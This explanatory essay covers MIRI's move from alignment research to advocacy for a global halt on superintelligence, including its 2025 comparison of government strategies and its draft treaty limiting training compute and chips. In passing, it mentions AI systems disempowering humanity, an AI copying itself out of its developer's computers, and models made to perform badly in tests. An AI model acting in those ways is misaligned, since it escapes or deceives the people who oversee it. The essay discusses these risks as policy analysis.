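Policymakers and their staff were the main audience. Some of them could not check MIRI's claims themselves, so Duleba also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. She wanted to reach the public because elected politicians try to please voters. Technical readers mattered too, because they were MIRI's strongest supporters and only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. She did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think MIRI needed to. That second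 view looks optimistic, because a legislator who cannot judge the argument will probably ask several such experts and find that most disagree with MIRI.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. She replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" it. She wrote that many other organisations were already making the moderate case, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also believed that audiences can tell when somebody is managing them, and that softened language would never persuade anyone to take measures this large. She accepted that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term and that, being new to politics, it was very likely making some mistakes.

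She divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, which would stay useful for years, and "wave" content, which would respond to the news. Somebody might hear of the danger on a talk show, look up MIRI's website or read its book, and then follow MIRI on social media. MIRI put the rock content first and planned a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the arguments the book would have to leave out. The last two became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement.

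MIRI would not organise protests or grassroots campaigns, although some of its staff joined protests as individuals. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he already faced more demands on his time and energy than he could meet, and Duleba hoped to find other spokespeople. It also would not focus on building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Duleba wrote that this work did not suit MIRI's strengths at the time and that others were already doing it. She also thought that nobody could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most until it was too late.

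That last reason applies the no-retries claim to persuasion. A campaigner against an unsafe aeroplane can point to a crash, but MIRI has to persuade governments before any event proves it right. Other groups can demonstrate weaker versions of the dangerous abilities, and Duleba supported such work. A sceptic can always answer that these demonstrations do not show what a much stronger system would do, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about reassuring tests of weaker systems.

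Duleba repeated that MIRI did not want to ban superintelligence forever. She thought that never building it would be a tragedy and that people should build it once they knew how to do so safely.

### Staff and money

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of MIRI's communications work alone since 2014. It hired three people by the end of April. *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, by Mitchell Howe, one of the new hires, describes a difficult first year. Everyone agreed on the danger and the need for a global halt, but disagreed about how to explain them. The senior staff knew the many ways in which clever technical people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught hard subjects to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. By the spring Duleba thought this disagreement was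 a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team missed its launch dates for the new website, and Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of the year.

MIRI also set up a Technical Governance Team to work out how regulation and international agreements could function in practice. The team began in the spring of 2024 with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and hoped to have between five and eight by the end of the year. Its first tasks included commenting on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on a framework for AI risks proposed by four senators.

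The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time, and MIRI said its leaders had considered several alternatives before deciding to part ways with the team. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. In December 2024 MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before", a staff member wrote in *What is MIRI currently doing*.

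MIRI's spending did not rise at first after the change of strategy. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and MIRI (2024) projected $5.6 million for 2024, with $16 million in reserve. A year later, MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left. It then had about seven full-time communications staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. Its middle projection for 2026 was $8 million, with roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. The research budget includes most of the governance work, so alignment receives only part of the $2.3 million.

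In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, testing whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These two gifts came to about seven times what the fundraiser's individual donors had given in total. The gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

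Donors had little to judge the new strategy by. One reader complained that the report for 2024 contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed, saying that most of the effort had gone into hiring and preparation and that it was reasonable for donors to wait. After the book appeared, an employee told prospective donors that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying each one. That approach may be sensible when success is unlikely, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the campaign is working.

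### Dissent over giving up research

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the January update. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but thought research was what it did best in the longer run. She wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and direct its technical work towards what regulators need, such as safety standards and ways of measuring whether a system meets them. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, addressed to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI laboratories. She expected to achieve more by influencing decisions in the laboratories and building a scientific consensus on the risks than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

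MIRI took up part of this advice, since the governance team that Thiergart helped start did much of the work she had described. MIRI and Thiergart still differ over the purpose of that work. A safety standard sets the conditions under which developers may continue, and it is useful only if someone can write a test that a dangerous system would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can write such a test for the first critical try. Thiergart thought that how to regulate by measurement was a scientific question, and that researchers should spend at least a year or two on it.

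The departure of the Agent Foundations team drew a different objection. Commenters on the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted more time for alignment would stop supporting people who might use that time. One argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insight, so a year's delay is worth little if nobody does useful work during it. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this kind.

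The multiplication favours MIRI more than the commenter suggested. A halt would give every alignment researcher in the world more time, and the team MIRI let go was a small part of that group. But by the same formula, MIRI has a reason to care who is doing the research when a halt begins. Researchers who leave the field for lack of money may not come back, and another reader reported that MIRI's apparent surrender had demoralised young people who might have joined the field.

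A reader of the January update thought MIRI had despaired too soon. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. If more people tried different approaches, the reader thought, alignment might be solved quickly, perhaps within ten years, as happened in physics. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but Einstein took the last step, and to most people his progress seemed sudden.

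The failure of 20 people is weak evidence that a problem will take 30 years, and equally weak evidence that ten will be enough. The comparison with physics also overlooks that alignment allows no retries. Physicists could test a wrong theory of the ether and discard it without anyone being harmed. A wrong theory of alignment might pass every test that people can safely run and then fail on the first critical try. The reader has a good case for putting more money into new approaches, but not much of a case against a halt, which would give those approaches more time to succeed.

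Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy since 2011, worried about what would happen if MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and laboratories then appeared to make progress on it. Even if the progress was an illusion, most people could not recognise it as one. Dai wrote that MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility, whether or not the progress was real, that nobody would listen to their other warnings about AI. He thought it unlikely that anyone could be so sure, this far ahead, how difficult alignment would be.

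One reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A member of MIRI's staff agreed, and said he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected researchers to solve alignment in time. He also noted that MIRI did not rest its whole public case on the most pessimistic claim. Policymakers can confirm fairly easily that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but they have no good way to check that a solution is generations away.

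Dai suggested also using other arguments, such as that people could not be trusted with godlike powers even if alignment succeeded. The MIRI employee was reluctant. He wrote that a government that hears about bad people using superintelligence may conclude that good people could use it too, and hurry to build it first. He thought it very unlikely that anybody could control the first such systems, so governments would be racing to build something none of them could use.

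These replies deal well with the possibility that MIRI is wrong, but less well with the possibility that it is right and the progress is an illusion. MIRI itself holds that good behaviour in weak systems proves little about strong ones, so it should expect to see convincing but false progress before the first critical try. The public would then lose faith in MIRI when its warning mattered most.

Dai also feared that if MIRI's errors discredited it, they would discredit everyone else calling for a pause, including people who had never shared MIRI's confidence. He himself put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 per cent, and the chance of doom even after successful alignment at about 50 per cent again, counting the loss of most of the future's value as doom. He thought the combined 75 per cent was more than enough to justify something like a pause.

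## The May 2025 comparison of four government strategies

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared a halt with other government strategies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four strategies that governments might follow as AI approaches superintelligence, assesses the dangers of each, and lists about 400 related research questions. Barnett and Scher wrote mainly for the US national security community and AI governance researchers, and they spoke for their team, not for MIRI as a whole.

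MIRI compares the strategies on four dangers. Loss of control means that AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, which MIRI thinks would probably end in extinction. Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, for example by making a biological weapon. War means a catastrophic conflict between great powers over AI. Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

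| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each strategy. Barnett and Scher assign no probabilities to them and do not say how to weigh one risk against another, such as war against lock-in.

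### What each strategy needs

They favour an off switch that leads to a halt and, like Bourgon, ask governments to build the off switch first. If governments used it in an emergency, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers, they would deal with the emergency and then pause dangerous development for months or years. If the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause alone and use its lead to negotiate. Otherwise, China would have to stop at the same time. The pause would give governments time to set up a moratorium lasting years, decades or even centuries, during which people could still use narrow AI in areas such as medicine.

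A halt requires enough governments to agree and a way to enforce the agreement, probably by controlling specialised chips. It fails if governments act too late, or if powerful models and efficient training methods have already spread beyond their reach. Barnett and Scher cite as precedents the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede that such bans usually covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful until its development has to stop. They rate lock-in as a medium danger because whoever controls the world's computing power could abuse it.

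In the second scenario, the US government takes control of domestic AI development, keeps the technology from its rivals, and races to superintelligence. It would probably use AI systems to do AI research, so that each generation sped up work on the next. It aims for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no other country could effectively challenge it. Barnett and Scher base the scenario on essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

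They list seven ways for the project to fail. China could overtake it, terrorists or rogue states could obtain its technology, or a rival could respond with sabotage or war. Progress could stall because there are too few chips or because automated research yields too little. The AI could be misaligned. A superintelligence might not give the United States a decisive advantage, perhaps because it could not prevent nuclear retaliation. The people in charge might abuse their power, or be too afraid of such abuse to use the AI at all.

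The project has to avoid all seven. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one after avoiding those before it, its overall chance would be 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 per cent. That figure is only illustrative, and a low chance of success does not imply a high chance of catastrophe, since a project that ran out of computing power would fail harmlessly. Of the seven, misalignment is the failure that would make even winning the race worthless. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the paper says that if the United States won, the AI systems themselves would "immediately or eventually end up with the power".

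Light-touch regulation, the third scenario, leaves private companies in charge, perhaps with government help on security. It resembles the situation in 2025, and MIRI still described the world that way in April 2026. It can last only while governments are content to stay out, and Barnett and Scher do not expect them to stay out once AI affects the balance of military power. Its particular weakness is that dangerous models spread when companies release them openly or fail to protect them from theft. Some supporters hope people can develop defensive technology faster than attackers develop weapons, an approach that Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls defensive acceleration. The defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, because threats of retaliation do not deter a suicide terrorist. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons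 will remain much easier to make than to stop.

In the last scenario, the United States and China threaten to wreck each other's most advanced AI projects, so neither dares to go beyond a certain level. They might corrupt training data, attack computers over the internet, or destroy datacenters. This works only if a country can notice and disable a forbidden project within the breakout time, which is how long the project needs to reach a dangerous capability. If noticing takes four months and sabotage takes two, a five-month breakout is too fast to stop. Countries could improve the odds by allowing inspections, or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling datacenters, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

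Under this arrangement, laboratories have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet exposed enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage them. It breaks down if projects become hidden or well defended, or if new methods need so few chips that nobody notices a project in time. An attack meant to stop a project could also start a war.

### How the alternatives are eliminated

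Barnett and Scher argue that every alternative to a halt carries an unacceptable risk, which leaves a halt as the most credible way to avoid extinction. They do not show that a halt is likely to happen. Much of their argument depends on their estimates that AI capable of catastrophe may arrive in the 2020s and that alignment may take decades. They refer readers to *AGI Ruin* and other earlier work for the case that alignment is hard, rather than arguing it at length. Readers unconvinced by those works would find little in the comparison to change their minds.

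The lack of retries is the decisive argument against the national project and light-touch regulation. Under both, competition sets the pace of development, so somebody probably builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Barnett and Scher write that racing "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems", because people have to go slowly to notice the others and fix them. With no retries, nobody could fix a missed problem afterwards, whichever country had missed it.

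The no-retries claim does not rule out the threat-of-sabotage strategy in the same way, because if the threats work, nobody reaches superintelligence. Barnett and Scher reject this strategy largely because they doubt it would stay stable and because its collapse could lead to war. The risk of misuse is mainly a reason to reject light-touch regulation, since a national project would at least try to keep its models away from terrorists. A war or an engineered pandemic could kill very many people, but it would probably leave survivors who could change course. These dangers are reasons for strong controls on AI even if people do get retries.

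If the loss-of-control column is removed from the table, a halt is still rated at least as safe as each rival on the three remaining dangers. But the ratings leave out the benefits of AI, and Barnett and Scher list the delay of those benefits as a drawback of halting. The case for a halt may therefore still need the no-retries claim, because the risk of losing control is what could justify the delay. Someone who thought alignment was easy could try to limit war and misuse with inspections and tight security, and would have little reason to give up decades of progress.

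The table also compares a halt that works with other strategies that may fail. The national project's high risk ratings reflect the ways it could go wrong, while the difficulty of achieving a halt appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. A fairer comparison would include failed attempts at a halt. For instance, a country might break the agreement, and the others would have to choose between accepting this and bombing its datacenters. A failed attempt might leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried, in which case trying would still make sense. But it could also waste a lead or cause a war, and the halt's low rating for war does not account for that.

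### Strategies outside the list

An argument by elimination can fail if it omits an option, and Barnett and Scher do not claim that their list is complete. They call the scenarios illustrative and expect some mixture of them. A government could, for example, leave AI in private hands but require companies to pass demanding safety tests before each larger training run. Several countries could also build advanced AI together without halting first. Barnett and Scher mention a joint scientific project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, but they place it after a halt has begun.

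They do discuss one intermediate option, Chips for Peace, as a possible outcome of light-touch regulation. In their version, the United States and China monitor each other's AI development closely and raise their systems' capabilities slowly, which would remove much of the pressure to race while preserving most of the benefits. They object that such an agreement would have to forbid misaligned AI while allowing more capable AI, and that no current method can reliably tell the two apart. The same objection applies to a system of safety tests.

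Given this answer, the argument can be made without a list. Either somebody builds a superintelligence before people know how to align it, or nobody does. If nobody does, it is because alignment research finished first or because something held every developer back. A joint project or a testing system could hold them back, provided it stopped development whenever tests could not show that the next system was safe. This would amount to a halt if development had to stop for decades, but it would be a real and much less burdensome alternative if alignment needed only a few months of extra care.

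### A national project with time to spare

The strongest argument for a national project is that a country far ahead of its rivals can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei has written that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". On this view, the United States would pool its chips and researchers, pull ahead of China, and use part of its lead to work on safety before taking the most dangerous steps. AI systems could do much of the safety research, so a short pause might produce work that would take people many years. The United States could then use its advantage to stop others from building dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher accept that centralising development could lengthen the lead and give the project more time.

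Such a project would need rules that made it use the time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds at which work must stop, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start. Developers would have to make a positive case that each new stage was safe before beginning it. A board of technical experts, authorized by Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.

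Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could write a sufficiently safe plan for such a project in the near future, because researchers understand AI systems so poorly. A board that rejects bad safety cases would not supply the missing science. They also doubt there would be enough time. If the project had a one-year lead and alignment would take people 20 years to solve, AI systems would have to do the research 20 times as fast as people. Systems that capable might already be too dangerous to trust with the work. The project's leaders would also have trouble knowing how large their lead was, since a rival could steal their model or make its own models perform badly in tests. Starting the project might also provoke China to race harder or attack the project.

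A national project could still succeed if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and a one-year lead would then be valuable. Barnett and Scher themselves want to prepare research tasks for AI systems in case such a project goes ahead. But if the work takes much longer than the lead, the United States cannot finish it unless China stops too. The best use of the lead would then be to negotiate a halt, and they urge any national project to be ready to do so. Stopping one central project might even be easier than stopping several competing companies. But the project's leaders would have to recognise the danger while they still believed they were winning, and then give up much of their power.

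### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, defends the other serious rival strategy. Early in 2025, he, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) assume that a great power will act to stop a rival from building something that could dominate it. They therefore consider sabotage likely whatever anyone recommends, and want governments to make it predictable by warning each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate.

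They think the threat is credible because the most advanced AI needs datacenters too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most laboratories have lax security. Their main example of a red line, the point at which a rival would step in, is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published a month before the four-way comparison, David Abecassis tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He thought that this red line came too late and would be hard to see. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. He also expected sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium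 centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A country that hoped to win lasting dominance, or feared that its rival would, might accept the delay and carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. US generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had objected that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear trigger for a response, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their system does not depend on retaliation, because states would disable a project before it succeeded.

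That answer makes detection crucial, because a superintelligence that nobody noticed in time might leave no one to respond. If the system had a 2 per cent chance each year of missing a project that led to catastrophe, the chance of at least one such failure over 30 years would be 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45 per cent. The same calculation applies to a halt, which also has to last until alignment is ready. A halt is safer in this respect only if its inspections and limits on chips make a missed project less likely.

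Defences against sabotage could make deterrence more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits deterrence with slowing both sides, but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid such defences, and say that a rival that built them would reveal its hostile intentions. Knowing those intentions would be useful, but the other side would still have to decide whether to attack.

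Abecassis proposed moving the red lines much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, both of which are easier to monitor. Threats would then prevent advanced AI altogether, which is close to enforcing a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to verified agreements, and doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The two positions therefore have much in common on inspection and enforcement. Barnett and Scher still want an agreement aimed at misalignment itself, because countries that had stopped fearing each other's ambitions might both go on to build superintelligence for profit.

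## The book's demand and the draft treaty of September 2025

Barnett and Scher compared a halt with its alternatives for an audience of specialists. Four months later, Yudkowsky and Soares asked general readers to support a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chapter 13 is titled "Shut It Down". In *Resources for Chapter 13*, a page on the book's website, they write that "the only real path forward" is a long global ban on advanced AI development.

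The website also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose fifteen articles show how governments could put such a ban into effect. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. They offer the text as an illustration for experts and negotiators to rework, and expect governments to divide the subject among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons.

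### From one attempt to a worldwide ban

The chapters before "Shut It Down" argue that developers would have to get alignment right the first time, and that AI research is far too immature for that. If both points are true, nobody should make the attempt yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to be worldwide because they think a misaligned superintelligence would kill people everywhere, and long because they think alignment may take a long time. Yudkowsky had given both reasons in TIME. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from the month before the book came out, Scher (2025) contrasted a long halt with plans for American companies to race ahead of China, which would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

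They want the ban to start soon because nobody knows which further advance would produce a superintelligence. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver cannot see the edge but knows it is getting closer, and ought to brake.

The force of this comparison depends on how near the edge might be. Suppose superintelligence needs between one and ten more tenfold increases in training compute, with each number equally likely. The next increase then has a 10 per cent chance of producing it, which is far too high for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. But someone who was sure that it needed at least five increases could allow four before braking. A halt would also delay whatever benefits more capable AI could bring, whereas braking delays the driver only a little.

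Barnett and Scher had asked governments to build an off switch first and use it later. The treaty's drafters mention this kind of smaller step in a footnote but do not recommend it. They think the situation is already out of hand and are not confident it will become much clearer before it is too late. They point to the work of MIRI's Technical Governance Team for governments that prefer smaller steps.

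### The limit of eight chips

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 unless international monitors can check what the chips are doing.

*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* defends the limit, while admitting that people would lose something under such a law. It argues that a limit set too low would slow a few people's progress on interesting projects, whereas "erring too high means everyone dies". It puts the price of nine H100s at $270,000 or more, so few hobbyists would notice the rule.

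This applies the no-retries claim to the choice of a chip limit. Governments can raise a limit that proves too strict, but they cannot lower one after somebody has built a superintelligence under it. However, the same reasoning would favour a limit of four chips over eight, and of none over four, because a lower limit is always safer. To stop at eight, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to believe that eight chips are safe enough and that the drawbacks of a stricter rule would outweigh the added safety.

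The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 chips. In Scher's talk a month earlier, the limit was still eight, as in the book. The draft treaty describes eight chips as clearly safe and 16 as "likely still safe for some time yet". It calls for the treaty's own agency to revise the limit.

### Limits on training

Article II of the draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Only the destruction itself would conclusively show that an AI met this definition, so the treaty limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, which governments can measure before training begins.

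A new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would administer the limits in Article IV:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report to the ISIA beforehand; the ISIA may refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

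Training the example model from earlier, with 500 billion weights, would take thirty times as many FLOP as the ceiling allows. A developer who stayed within the ceiling and used the same 10 trillion tokens of training text could train a model of about 17 billion weights.

Post-training means further training of an existing model, for example to make it better at following instructions. The draft treaty also counts any new training of an AI built before the treaty took effect as post-training. A company could therefore keep running its old models, however large, but could use at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on a run to improve one. Article IV does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they do not, a developer could split a long run into shorter ones, each below the reporting level.

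To get approval for a medium-sized run, a country would send the ISIA the training code and a FLOP estimate, and let the agency's staff see the data under supervision. If the ISIA did not answer within 30 days, the run could start, but the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. During the run it could ask for copies of the model, and it could order a stop if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. The ISIA's Executive Council could also allow exceptions above the ceiling by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

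The limits are deliberately low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the same limits in the later November version, puts the ceiling slightly below the compute used for two near-frontier models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>). A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not think current frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants the ceiling well below the compute they use because nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence needs. It calls even 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP "a gamble", because that might be enough for someone to build a superintelligence with the methods and data that existed before the agreement.

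A reader of the November version thought MIRI was too cautious. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 16 H100s working at half their rated speed would need nearly 2,000 years for one. Since such runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, governments could safely allow smaller ones. But improving methods weaken this argument, and MIRI suspects that the best existing models are already close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research by themselves. If MIRI is right, a limit set at the size of today's largest runs would leave little margin.

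### Chips and factories

Under Article V, countries would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it with the ISIA. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the ISIA certified its destruction.

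Owners could keep their chips. Large datacenters could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The drafters think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s, and can probably find one with 10,000, because of its size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) estimates that detection becomes unreliable at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not actively hide them. The legal limit of 16 is therefore several hundred times smaller than the clusters governments could reliably find from outside. To enforce it, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and most companies' willingness to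 obey the law.

New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. TSMC probably makes the most common type in only two or three plants. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under Article VI, the ISIA would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping production entirely would be simple. The drafters let production continue because people could still use the chips to run existing AIs.

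Members could normally buy chips from each other, but the ISIA would by default refuse any sale to a non-member. The drafters hope this will persuade countries to join. They are more careful with chipmaking machines, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built its own factories and then left could go on producing chips for much longer.

Article VII suggests several ways to check what a cluster is computing once it has been found: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, and repeating part of a declared calculation elsewhere to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would make training a large model inefficient, because chips training it together must constantly exchange their adjustments to its weights. Ordinary use would be largely unaffected, since chips that only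 run a finished model have little to exchange. Scher said research on all these methods was at an early stage. If the ISIA could not be sure what a cluster was computing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### The ban on research

Article VIII is meant to keep better methods from weakening the ceiling. It restricts research into more capable or efficient frontier models, better AI chips and ways of making them, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. It also restricts research into training on consumer hardware or on computers spread across many locations, because such training would make the chip rules easier to evade. The ISIA would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

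In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary computers, the measures needed to stop them would become onerous and would fail sooner. They accept that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some people might share results through an underground network. They expect a ban to slow research a great deal, but do not claim it would stop completely.

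To verify the ban, the ISIA could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations doing similar work. In support, the drafters cite an estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But far more people could contribute one useful improvement to an algorithm, and Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

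The drafters' main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which led to the doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. A democracy has therefore tried such a restriction, but it is unclear whether American courts would accept one on research in universities and private companies.

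### Who would decide, and how quickly

Under Article III, the ISIA would have an Executive Council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and all treaty members, with one vote each, would elect the other ten. Unlike on the Security Council, no member would have a veto.

If delay would be dangerous, the agency's director-general could immediately lower the FLOP limits or the cluster limit, or widen the list of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the council could not reach a consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present would decide. Ten members would be a quorum, so six could confirm a change that bound every country in the treaty. Governments rarely hand over this much power, but without it they might spend months negotiating a new limit while somebody trained a dangerous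 model under the old one.

A majority of the council could also order an inspection of a suspected site. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the number. The country would have to approve the inspectors, so the ISIA would keep lists of inspectors approved in advance to avoid delay.

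Members would also gather intelligence on one another with satellites and other means, and would promise not to hide anything from this monitoring. They would offer asylum to anyone put in danger by reporting a secret project.

### The clauses that assume no second chance

Most arms-control treaties can survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet governments still credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. The drafters think a treaty on superintelligence could not survive even one failure. In a note to Article I, they compare the danger from a single superintelligence built by a non-member to that from a mass thermonuclear exchange.

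This is why Article I goes further than a ban on superintelligence. Members would also give up activities that "materially advance" towards it, because it is uncertain when further progress would produce one. The drafters assume that nobody could dismantle a superintelligence, so they ban the steps that lead to it. A treaty against an ordinary weapon can prohibit just the finished weapon, since inspectors who find one can have it dismantled.

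It also explains why, under Article II, members will presume that anyone who trains an AI beyond the limits without the ISIA's permission is aiming for superintelligence. Governments cannot easily see a developer's intentions, and a developer who built a superintelligence by accident would be just as dangerous as one who did it on purpose. Under this rule, governments need to establish only how much training took place and whether the ISIA had authorised it.

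The presumption matters most under Article XII, on "Protective Actions". If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, it may take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent this, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The target may be another member, a country that never signed or a private group. Except in an emergency, governments would first have to try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

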